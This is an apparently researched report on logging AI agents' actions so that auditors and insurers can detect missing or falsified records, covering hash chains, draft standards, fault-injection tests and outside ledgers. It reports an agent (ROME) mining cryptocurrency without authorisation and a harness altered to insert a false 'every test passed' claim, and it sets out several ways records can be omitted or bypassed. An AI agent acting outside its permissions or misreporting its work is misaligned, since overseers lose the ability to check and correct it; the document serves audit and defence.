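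The Ethereum figures suggest that operators can have considerable discretion over what they include if submitters can use other operators. Nearly half the blocks excluded sanctioned transactions, which delayed those transactions by seconds. A single operator using the same discretion would have kept them out entirely.

For payment records, a reasonable compromise would be to require operators to accept the 32-byte hash of a record from any identified client, up to an agreed daily limit, but let them refuse to store or publish the record itself. The customer's medical history would then never appear in public, and spam would take up little space. The wholesaler could still prove later that E5 existed by a certain time, if it kept the record. The supplier would lose the most, since its monitor cannot spot a wrong account number in a hash.

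## How do proposed logs of AI agents' actions deal with missing entries?

Some proposals number an agent's records, and others pair each request with its result, so that readers can notice when a record is missing. Neither method can reveal an action that nobody recorded at all, so a few designs block each action until they have stored a record of it.

A company that runs an AI agent has much less to lose by leaving something out of the log than a certificate authority does. Browsers reject certificates without receipts, so an authority can't sell a certificate it hasn't logged. A supplier's bank will accept the wholesaler's money whether or not the payment is in a log. If the wholesaler leaves out E5, its agent keeps working and its insurer doesn't find out. A bank could enforce logging as browsers do, by holding each payment until it sees a receipt, but the Emirdag draft doesn't require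 this. Under the draft, the company records each action after completing it.

### Records 41, 42 and 43

Emirdag's April 2026 draft, which carried an expiry date of 15 October, requires exactly one record for every "material" action. An action is material if it moves money, creates or changes a contract, touches regulated data, seriously affects someone's rights, or commits another system to something that is hard to undo. The submitter signs each record and sends it to the independent custodian that runs the log.

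Each agent has its own chain of records. Every record has a number one higher than the last and a chain hash that depends on the record before it. For record 42:

c42 = H(d42 || c41 || t42 || agent)

Here d42 is the hash of the record's contents, c41 is the chain hash of record 41, t42 is the time the action finished, and "agent" is the agent's identifier. The submitter signs the record's number as well as the hashes. The custodian must reject a record if its number or the previous hash is wrong, and anyone who reads the chain later can repeat both checks.

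Suppose record 42 is E5, the payment to the wrong account, and record 43 is a harmless order. The custodian has admitted both and now wants to hide only 42:

| What the custodian tries | What a reader finds |
|---|---|
| Show 41, then 43 | The numbers skip one, and 43 contains c42 where c41 should be |
| Renumber 43 as 42 | The submitter's signature on that record no longer verifies |
| Put another record in place of 42 | The custodian can't produce the submitter's signature, and 43 still contains the old c42 |
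| Remove both 42 and 43 | Nothing wrong, because 41 looks like the latest record |

Because the submitter has signed the order of the records, the custodian can't remove record 42 without also removing every record after it. The operator of a certificate log, by contrast, can drop a single entry because it assigns the positions itself.

The signatures also limit split views. The custodian can't show the insurer one record 42 and the supplier another unless the submitter signs both. Without the submitter's help, the custodian can only show some readers an older, shorter chain.

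The custodian could instead refuse record 42 when it arrives. It would then have to refuse 43 too, because 43 builds on 42. That would stop the agent's whole log, which people are much more likely to notice than one missing payment. But the wholesaler can restart the log by giving its next payment the number 42, and the refused payment then leaves no gap.

An accidental outage could cause the same problem. The custodian must reject any record that the submitter captured more than 300 seconds before sending it. Suppose the wholesaler captures record 42 at 09:00, but the custodian's servers are down until 09:10. By then the record is too old, and without it the custodian can't admit 43. Emirdag gives no procedure for this case. The wholesaler would have to enter a false capture time or leave the payment out and reuse its number. The time limit makes it harder to add convenient records long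 after the event, but a log for real payments would need a way to accept late records and mark them as late.

### Actions that leave no gap

Emirdag also considers an attacker who takes over the capture pipeline, the software that turns an agent's actions into records. According to the draft, a gap in the numbers or an odd timestamp "provides evidence of suppression even if the pipeline itself is compromised".

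Numbering the records exposes some missing entries. If the pipeline has already signed records 42 and 43 and an attacker then deletes 42, the gap in the numbering reveals the deletion. But an attacker who controls the pipeline can leave an action out before it gets a number. If the pipeline ignores a payment at 10:00, for example, the next payment becomes record 42 and the numbering has no gap. Emirdag's proposal requires the submitter to keep its signing key in a separate hardware device, but the device only signs the records it receives, so it can't detect a payment that the pipeline ignored.

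Timestamps do little to reveal missing entries. If record 41 is from 09:58 and record 42 is from 10:03, the agent may have had nothing to do for five minutes. The gap would look odd only if the agent normally acted more often, for example by making a payment every minute.

A company can also keep an entire agent out of the log. The submitter assigns each agent's identifier, and every identifier has its own chain. If the wholesaler runs a second purchasing agent and never submits anything for it, the log has no chain for that agent and so no gap to detect.

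Records at the end of a chain can be removed even after the custodian has admitted them. As the table shows, a chain that stops at 41 passes every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that anyone who holds a later entry can detect such a cut, so an insurer with a copy of record 43 would notice. A company may well switch off an agent straight after a serious accident, which would make the record it most wants to hide one of the last in the chain. The submitter could send a routine record every hour, even if the agent has done nothing, and a closing record when it retires the agent. An insurer that expected those records would notice if the chain stopped early.

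Emirdag also allows a second arrangement, in which the custodian assigns each number when it admits a record. The draft does not explain how the submitter can sign a number that the custodian has not yet assigned. Letting the custodian assign numbers gives it back some of the power of a certificate log's operator. It can ignore E5 and give number 42 to the next payment. The wholesaler will know it never got a receipt for E5, but readers will see an unbroken chain.

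| Who wants to hide something | If the submitter assigns the numbers | If the custodian assigns the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter alone | Any action that it never numbers | Any action that it never submits |
| Custodian alone | The end of the chain | The end of the chain, or a single record that it refuses on arrival |
| Both together | Any record | Any record |

Having the submitter assign the numbers is safer because it takes power away from the custodian without giving the submitter any new power.

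Emirdag acknowledges the problem in the last row. If the submitter and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or change records, and readers who rely only on that custodian's receipts won't notice. The draft calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". To remove record 42, for example, the wholesaler would sign the old record 43 again as number 42, and the custodian would issue a new receipt. The insurer could still catch them if it had kept the original receipt for 43, which gives the same record a different number and chain hash. But if they agree to leave E5 out before recording it, no old receipt will reveal the omission.

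### One outcome for every request

Even an unbroken chain doesn't show whether a particular record should have been followed by another. The draft *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, version 04, 24 October 2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that generate text, images or other content. It cites a January 2026 incident in which, according to Kamimura, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that its moderation worked. Outsiders could not check how often Grok had refused.

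Under Kamimura's rule, a company first records an attempt, meaning that it has received a request. Each recorded attempt must then have exactly one outcome: the system refused, it generated the content, or it failed with an error. The totals must satisfy

attempts = refusals + generations + errors

For example, a company might log 1,000 attempts in a day, with 60 refusals, 930 generated images and 10 errors. If it deletes the record of one embarrassing image, the log will have 1,000 attempts but only 999 outcomes. An auditor can find the attempt without an outcome and ask the company about it.

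Each outcome must refer to its own attempt, and no two outcomes may refer to the same one. Matching totals alone would not reveal that one attempt has no outcome if another has two.

The company can get around the rule by deleting the attempt along with the image's record, which leaves 999 attempts with 999 matching outcomes. Kamimura concedes this in version 04. Detecting the deletion requires a commitment to the whole set of records, such as the transparency log itself. Once both records are in the log, its consistency proofs would reveal their removal, so the company has to delete the pair before submitting it.

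A company may have plenty of time to drop records before submitting them. It must create the attempt record before its safety check begins, so it can't wait to see the result before deciding whether to record the request. But it doesn't have to submit the record right away. For the most basic deployments, Kamimura suggests keeping records locally and submitting them once a day. A company that did this could look through the day's records each evening and submit only the pairs of attempt and outcome records it liked. For high-assurance deployments, Kamimura suggests submitting records within seconds, which makes this much harder.

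A company could also record a false outcome, such as labeling the harmful image an "error", and the totals would still add up. If an outcome is missing, the company can say that a person is still reviewing the request, because the draft sets no fixed deadline for outcomes.

The previous version said that recording attempts first "prevents" selective logging. In version 04, Kamimura makes the weaker claim that it makes such logging detectable among the attempts that a company submits. A system that bypasses the log entirely remains undetectable. Kamimura mentions trusted hardware as an outside aid, but says it would not by itself show that every request had a record.

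The rule would also work for agents, although Kamimura wrote it for content and refers readers to another draft for refused agent actions. The wholesaler could record each order to pay a supplier as an attempt and the bank's response as its outcome. Numbering these records in one chain would strengthen both methods. If the attempt were number 42 and its outcome number 43, deleting both would leave a gap between 41 and 44.

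These proposals have had little practical use. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the draft. The draft's organisation, the VeritasChain Standards Organization, has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against the draft's record formats. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of such records as evidence.

### Which records are due, and when?

An auditor needs a deadline to tell a missing outcome from a slow one. In *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, Wu and Zhang (2026) propose that a company write down in advance which events require a record, who must produce it, what it must contain and when it must reach the auditor.

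In their main example, an agent asks an identity service to disable an account. The times are in arbitrary units:

| Record | Due | Arrives |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent was meant to do | 2 | 1 |
| The exact request it prepared | 3 | 2 |
| The decision to allow the request | 5 | 5 |
| Approval for sending | 8 | 7 |
| The request as sent | 9 | 8 |
| A status report, "outcome unknown" | 15 | 12 |
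| The final result | 30 | 40 |

At time 31, the auditor reports INCOMPLETE because the final result is overdue. The status report was truthful and arrived on time, but it can't replace the final result. At time 41, the auditor has everything and reports COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE, but still notes the missed deadline. The final result counts as late even though its creation time is 25, because the deadline applies to when the auditor receives the record.

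If the company's software had refused the request, only four records would be due: the first two, the decision and a record of the refusal. The auditor needs positive evidence of a refusal and can't infer one from the absence of later records. Otherwise the wholesaler could make a payment, delete its records and claim that the agent had decided not to pay.

The third possible result is UNKNOWN. An auditor who finds no record after a partial search must report this, because the record may be somewhere else. To report INCOMPLETE, the auditor needs good reason to believe that the search covered every place where a valid record could be.

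The auditor also has to report UNKNOWN when asked whether all of an agent's attempts have records if there is no full list of attempts. A perfect set of records for one payment can't show whether another payment went unrecorded. An insurer that followed this rule could call the file on payment E3 complete, but it would need an independent list of all payments in March before it could call the records for that month complete.

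Wu and Zhang's method is only as strict as the rules a company writes for itself. If the wholesaler's rules don't require a final result from the bank, its files can count as "complete" without one. The insurer should therefore agree on the rules with the wholesaler before any dispute. Wu and Zhang have tried the method only on invented cases like the one above, and they assume in those cases that the auditor knows everything that triggers a record.

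### No record, no action

All the methods so far let an agent act first and look for the record afterwards. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tests the reverse order. The system in the study, Oathpost, includes a service that approves or denies each action an agent wants to take:

1. The agent's software sends the planned action to the service and waits.
2. The service checks the action against the company's policy.
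3. It adds its decision to a hash chain in a database and waits until the database has saved the record to disk.
4. Only then does it send the answer. If it can't save the record, it sends an error instead.
5. If the agent's software gets an error or no answer, it blocks the action, provided that the company has chosen the strict setting.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters if the system crashes. Suppose an agent asks to refund $450, gets approval and pays the customer, and then the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The chain still verifies after the restart because it is only shorter, as it would be if someone had cut it at record 41. No one can then find out who authorised the refund.

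Shaw tried to cause such losses by breaking parts of the system while it handled about 30 requests a second. The 13 kinds of fault included crashes, frozen programs, cut connections, a slow network and a full disk. Shaw ran the test five times with each fault and five times without one, for 70 runs in all. The test program kept its own list of the answers it received and compared that list with the chain after each run.

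| Result of the 70 runs | Count |
|---|---|
| Requests | 155,946 |
| Requests that received a decision | 125,112 |
| Requests that received an error | 29,166 |
| Requests that received no answer | 1,668 |
| Received decisions missing from the chain | 0 |
| Requests with two decision records | 0 |
| Records without a request | 0 |

To check that the test program could detect a loss, Shaw also ran a weakened version in which the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. Five crashes lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. The chain passed verification every time, but the test program found all the losses.

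The system lost none of the 125,112 decisions in Shaw's test, but the risk of loss was concentrated in the fraction of a second around each fault, and most kinds of fault occurred only five times. Shaw therefore warns against treating the decisions as independent trials, which would imply that the chance of losing any one of them is probably below 3/125,112, or about 0.002%. Shaw also built the system and the test, and ran everything on one laptop.

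Saving each record first adds delay and accounts for about 45% of the service's work on a decision at low load. One customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. That is about five million decisions a day, far more than the wholesaler's agent is likely to need.

The limit arises because the service has to add records to a chain one at a time. Each addition takes about 13 milliseconds, which allows about 77 a second. A distant database would slow the service much further. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to every exchange with the database, the service delivered only about one decision a second. An outside custodian that assigned the numbers would cause similar delays. If each record had to wait 100 milliseconds for an answer, an agent could log at most ten records a second. That is enough for paying suppliers but might be too slow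 for trading shares.

### What blocking leaves open

Shaw's design gives agents something close to a browser that rejects certificates without receipts. But the agent's owner runs the service, whereas a certificate authority does not run the browsers that check its certificates.

The owner can turn the checks off or go around them. Shaw assumes that every action passes through the service, but if the wholesaler's agent also has a password for the bank's website, it can pay there without the service recording it. The study also assumes an honest owner. A dishonest one could delete the newest records before a signed checkpoint covered them, and at times several hundred records were not yet covered.

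*Right to History* has the same limitation. In that design, a small trusted program called a kernel sits between the agent and the computer and records every action that needs permission. The agent can't bypass the kernel, but a user with full control of the machine can stop it and rewrite the stored records. These designs are therefore better at catching a misbehaving agent than a dishonest company.

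Oathpost's guarantee also depends on the company choosing a stricter setting than the default. By default, an action runs when the service doesn't answer, and the agent's software saves a note on its own disk that no decision was available. An attacker could crash the database first and then use the agent while no decisions were being recorded. The note would be the only trace, and the attacker might also control the machine it's on.

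Still, there is a good case for letting some actions through. When Shaw killed the database for 20 seconds, the service refused about nine out of ten requests sent in that time. An hour-long outage could stop the wholesaler's payments for the whole hour, and an attacker could halt the business just by attacking the log. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that lets a company choose which types of tool to block during an outage. The wholesaler could block payments but let the agent go on reading price lists.

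A record in Shaw's chain also doesn't prove that the action took place. In the 70 runs, 287 requests had a record but the client never got an answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the two seconds that the agent's software would normally wait. Under the strict setting, the chain would list an approval for each approved action in these groups even though the agent never carried it out. This is the safer kind of error, but an auditor who added up the approved payments would overstate the total, so Shaw advises combining the chain with the application's own log.

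### The EU's logging duty

Emirdag, Kamimura and Shaw all mention the EU AI Act, which has a logging rule for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use. Shaw says other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months.

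The rule does not apply yet. *Right to History*, written in February 2026, gives the start date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, just six days before the old date. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* page now lists two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 12 applies from |
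|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that orders stock and pays suppliers does not obviously belong to either group, so the wholesaler may never have to comply.

Read literally, Article 12 requires a system to be capable of recording events, and a company could meet that requirement with an ordinary log file that its own staff can edit. The article does not specify how complete the logs must be or how to detect a missing record, and it does not require hash chains, receipts or an outside custodian. Emirdag summarizes the article as "tamper-resistant logging", but it does not mention tampering.

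Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum log contents. They must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. No comparable list exists for an agent's payments or contracts. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls would not be enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

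Technical standards may supply some of the detail. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026, and its first part covers logging. An international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by June, but Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was finished.

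## What can reveal an action that was never submitted?

Revealing an action that was never submitted requires a second record of the same events, kept by a party that neither the submitter nor the log's operator controls. Suppose the wholesaler runs the log, or the operator agrees to help it. The agent sends E5 to the wrong account, and nobody submits a record. There is no receipt to audit, no refusal for a witness to report and no gap in the numbering. Every reader sees the same consistent log. Emirdag's draft concedes that its receipts fail against this kind of collusion. But the bank that moved the money has an entry for E5 in its own books.

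### Two histories with the same log

Zhao's proof about two histories with identical records starts from a claim that an auditor has to check, such as "every payment our agent made in March went to an approved account". The auditor returns SUPPORTED if the records cover every payment and each one complied, CONTRADICTED if the records establish at least one violation, and UNDECIDABLE otherwise.

The proof uses a simple model:

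- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records an action it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a bank, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it.
- A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never returns SUPPORTED for a false claim or CONTRADICTED for a true one.

If the wholesaler and the log's operator collude, both belong to the audited party, and the operator's signatures are no longer independent evidence. Now compare two histories of March:

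| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent made | E1 to E4, all to approved accounts | E1 to E4, and E5 to a wrong account |
| Log the insurer reads | E1 to E4, signed | E1 to E4, signed |
| The wholesaler's claim | True | False |

By Zhao's lemma, a sound rule that uses only the log must return UNDECIDABLE for both histories. It must return the same verdict for both, but SUPPORTED would be wrong in history 2 and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in history 1.

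A corollary extends this result to whole classes of evidence. If the audited party could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records, no sound rule can return SUPPORTED. Signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the submitted entries do not help the insurer here, even with cosignatures from 20 honest witnesses, because E5 is not among those entries.

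Refuting a claim is easier than confirming one. One bank entry showing that the agent paid a wrong account contradicts the wholesaler's claim, even if half the other records are missing. To confirm the claim, the insurer needs evidence that covers every payment.

### What the proof assumes

The lemma is almost pure logic, so the result depends mostly on the corollary's premise that an extra action could leave the independent records unchanged. That premise is plainly true if the insurer reads only the wholesaler's log, but false if all the agent's payments must go through one bank and the insurer has that bank's complete statement. The result therefore does not rule out confirming a claim, but the evidence has to include records that any extra action would change.

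The other assumptions matter more when the insurer uses the bank's records. If a bank employee deletes the entry for E5 as a favour, the bank is no longer an accurate, independent writer. If a dismissed employee of the wholesaler could forge an entry in the agent's log, that entry would not prove that the agent acted.

Soundness is also a strict standard, because a sound rule can never be wrong. Insurers routinely accept some risk of error, and the lemma still allows an insurer to decide that a log is probably complete. But the insurer would need some evidence about how often actions go missing.

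### Three emails or four

In a case Zhao constructed, a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email the summaries. The mail gateway recorded one more email than the agent's log. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a more specific claim: for every email with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person approved each recipient and attachment beforehand.

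The auditor also has a third set of records, from an authorization server that logs approvals. The verdict differs from email to email:

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records agree on the recipient and attachment | Complied |
| tx-23 | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
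| Fourth email | The gateway has it; the agent's log does not, and the server has no approval | Undecidable |

The gateway's record reveals the fourth email but does not show who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao suggests that the gateway also record which program sends each message.

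The same problem could arise with E5 if the wholesaler's staff and its agent shared one bank login, because the wholesaler could say that an employee made the payment. A separate bank account for the agent would remove most of the doubt about who paid.

### Can a careful reader spot what is missing?

An insurer without a second record might look for something odd in the log itself. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Hearsay*. They studied the harness, the software that passes messages between an AI model and its tools and records the run.

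They first had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, requiring it to quote a file and line for each verdict. It found no framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three have an append-only log, but the harness writes it. The other thirteen have nothing of the kind. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no record that an outsider could check independently of the harness.

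They then made a harness called aider falsify its own records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain in aider's record still verified in all 28 runs, because it detects only changes made after the record is written.

In a separate test, readers saw 115 original records and 115 copies with one change each. They read one record at a time and had to say whether someone had altered it:

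| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Originals flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five unaltered records as suspect. The researchers tried to make the changes subtle, so clumsier tampering might be easier to spot.

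Omissions were particularly hard to detect. When the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful, neither could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones. A more capable model may pick up more clues, but if the omission leaves no clue, the lemma applies to that model too.

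### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues built a second record, which they call a ledger. A separate program logs every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness starts and every file it changes. The harness can't write to the ledger.

An auditor compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, while one found only in the record was invented or rewritten. The comparison is mechanical, so it doesn't depend on a reader noticing something odd.

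| Test | Omissions found | Inventions found | Rewrites found | Total | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New runs with GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Held-out records in five formats | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |

The false-alarm figure in the second row depends on which exemptions count. A harness legitimately writes some text that it never sends to the model, and the checks have to ignore it. The researchers added some of these exemptions after reading the held-out records. The checks flagged one clean record with the full list of exemptions, but 37 with only those the researchers had named beforehand. The GPT-5.5 test is better evidence because the researchers fixed all the rules before those runs began. They later tested two more harnesses under the same rules, and the checks found 52 of 56 alterations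 and flagged none of 56 clean records.

The zero in the first row is the number of false alarms for invented or rewritten text. The check for omissions reported missing material in 15 of those 84 records, all from a harness called SWE-agent. The material was indeed missing, although nobody had tampered with the records.

SWE-agent rejects any reply that contains more than one tool call and asks the model for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Across 28 runs, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because they came in groups and 14 because they contained an argument it did not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

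Leaving refused calls out of the records is less serious than leaving out a completed payment, because the calls were only attempts. But an auditor might well want to know that an agent had tried to delete a database, even if the software stopped it. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had the ledger.

A second record can also be wrong if somebody feeds it false information. In another experiment, the researchers changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The log of messages therefore contained the false result too. The log of processes still had the true exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

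### When the wholesaler owns the ledger

The experiment assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. If the wholesaler runs it, the wholesaler can delete E5 there too, leaving the insurer with only the wholesaler's account.

Dai and colleagues therefore checked their ledger against the model provider's stored copies. For the three harnesses in the GPT-5.5 test, the provider had copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched. For the two harnesses tested later, it returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

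They retrieved each copy using the identifier of its call. An insurer that did the same would need those identifiers. If the wholesaler supplied them, it could leave out the calls that led to E5, and all the remaining copies would still match. The insurer would therefore need the provider to list every call from the wholesaler's account.

### Who could keep a second record?

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requests a task, the company that deploys the agent, the software that runs it and the service that receives its request may all be separate parties. Several of them could therefore have their own evidence of the same payment.

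| Keeper | What it sees | What it misses | What it could reveal about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment network | Amount, time, payer and payee account | Actions that move no money, and payments through another provider | Suppliers, prices and spending habits |
| Mail gateway | Sender, recipient, time and attachments | Messages sent from other accounts or apps | Who corresponds with whom, and perhaps the contents |
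| Model provider | What the agent reads, and the actions it requests | Whether an action succeeded, and work done by other models | Customer files and anything else in the agent's prompts |
| Supplier or other counterparty | Its own dealings with the agent | Everyone else's dealings | One business relationship |
| Cloud or network company | Connections and traffic patterns | Usually the purpose of an action | Which services a company uses, and when |

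These records also differ in detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage (whether an action appears at all) from fidelity (whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action). A network company's record might show the connection the agent used for E5 without the account number. The bank's record has the account number, but probably not why the agent chose it.

An outside record has already exposed unexpected behaviour by a real agent. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* describes ROME, an experimental agent still in training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers at first dismissed the alerts as an ordinary security incident. As with Zhao's fourth email, people could tell from the outside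 record that something had happened before they knew who was responsible.

Payment companies are starting to keep more detailed records of agents' purchases, which an auditor could use to find purchases missing from another log. Mastercard, for example, has worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized an agent to do. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, the record combines the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. This would help settle whether a customer had approved a purchase, but it also puts a person's identity, wishes and spending in one place. An auditor could use these records to check only purchases made through the system.

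### Receipts from the other side

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent uses should issue receipts. In this design, called Sello, the bank would handle E5 as follows:

1. The agent shows the bank a signed permission that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The bank makes the payment and writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the request and response.
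3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. The owner finds the receipt by using a hash of the permission, then decrypts it.

A compromised agent can't forge or remove the receipt because the bank signs and publishes it. In Figuera's tests, creating one took about half a millisecond of computing time.

But Sello protects the agent's owner, which here is the wholesaler. Unless the wholesaler shares the rest, the insurer can read only the unencrypted part of each receipt, which names the service that signed it and contains the hash of the permission. If the insurer knows which permission the agent used, it can count five receipts from the bank and find only four payments in the wholesaler's log. The wholesaler could defeat this check by giving the agent a second permission that the insurer doesn't know about.

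Figuera also warns that a log's operator might return only ten of twenty matching receipts, each with a valid proof. A full copy of the log would solve that problem. More fundamentally, services have little reason to issue receipts at all, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

More simply, each company can sign a record of what its own agents do, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The signature commits the company to its account, though it does not prove that an action took place. If the wholesaler's and a supplier's signed records disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

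The wholesaler could also sign a statement that its list is complete. Shaw reports that the latest revision of Agent Audit Trail, a draft standard, adds signed completeness statements. If the wholesaler signs that its agent made four payments in March and the bank's books later show five, the insurer can prove that the statement was false without having to prove that somebody should have submitted E5.

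### How much would the insurer need to see?

Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and storage time. The insurer might not need the wholesaler's full bank statement. If the agent has its own account, the bank could report just the number of payments and their total each month. If the bank reported five payments and the log showed four, the insurer would learn of the omission without seeing any supplier's name. It could then ask for details of the payment that did not match.

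This would be harder with a model provider. A count of model calls is a poor guide to how many payments they led to, and a more useful answer could require the text of the calls, which might include customer files unrelated to E5. For payments, the bank is the better source on both accuracy and privacy.

The insurer also needs a right to the records. A bank will not normally send a customer's data to an insurer, so the wholesaler would have to consent in the insurance contract. The insurer would be wise to get that consent before the policy begins, since the wholesaler has good reason to refuse after E5.

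### Estimating how many actions are missing

If several incomplete records exist, an auditor can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Suppose the agent's log lists 90 payments, the accounting system lists 80, and 72 appear in both. The agent's log includes 72 of the 80 payments in the accounting system, or 90%. If it also includes 90% of all payments, there were 90 / 0.9 = 100 in total. Together, the two records list 98 different payments, so about two would be missing from both.

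Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this by repeatedly shutting down logging software while it received recorded agent activity. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run appeared in no log. The method gave a range that included the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting those as failures gives 269 of 300.

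The estimate's accuracy depended heavily on which records Theodoro used. The successful estimate compared the activity logs with the final state of the system, such as which database entries had changed. When Theodoro used only two activity logs that failed at the same time, the estimated range was right in 10 of the 277 runs.

The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, agents could act through a tool, and no log listed the individual actions they took with it. The range was right only 76% of the time. In another simulation, the activity logs lost somewhat more of the actions that the final state could not show, and the range was right only 19% of the time.

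This method is useful for measuring accidental losses but poorly suited to finding E5. The live test had no adversary. If the wholesaler deletes E5 from both the agent's log and the accounting system, the three numbers in the example and the resulting estimate are the same as if the payment had never happened. Even from a correct estimate of two missing payments, the insurer could not tell which ones they were.

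### How an action could avoid every record

A company that controls its agent can send actions through channels the insurer does not monitor. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run on a user's own machine and work through files, commands, email, web services and other accounts. Some can install new tools or change their own code. Such an agent's actions need not all pass through a single gateway.

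Suppose the wholesaler plans from the start to hide a payment. It runs a downloadable model on its own server, so no model provider has a copy of the prompts. The agent pays from an account at a second bank, and the payee agrees to say nothing. The second bank has a good record of the payment, but the insurer doesn't know to ask for it. If the insurer checks the first bank's complete statement, it can confirm a claim about payments from that account, but not a claim about all the agent's payments.

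Some actions involve no outside party. If the agent reads a customer's medical file and shows it to a curious employee, no money moves and no message leaves the company. The only evidence may be in the wholesaler's own systems, where the wholesaler can delete it. Figuera raises a similar problem for Sello, where an agent that uses no participating service leaves no receipts and looks the same as an agent that did nothing. A possible remedy is to require regular receipts from a chosen set of services, which could show that the agent was still running but not what else it did.

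Collusion gets harder as more parties hold evidence. The wholesaler would need help from the log operator, the bank and the supplier to hide E5 from an insurer that checks all three. The supplier is unlikely to help because the money in E5 was meant for it. It has an unpaid invoice in its own books and will probably ask the wholesaler what happened to the payment.
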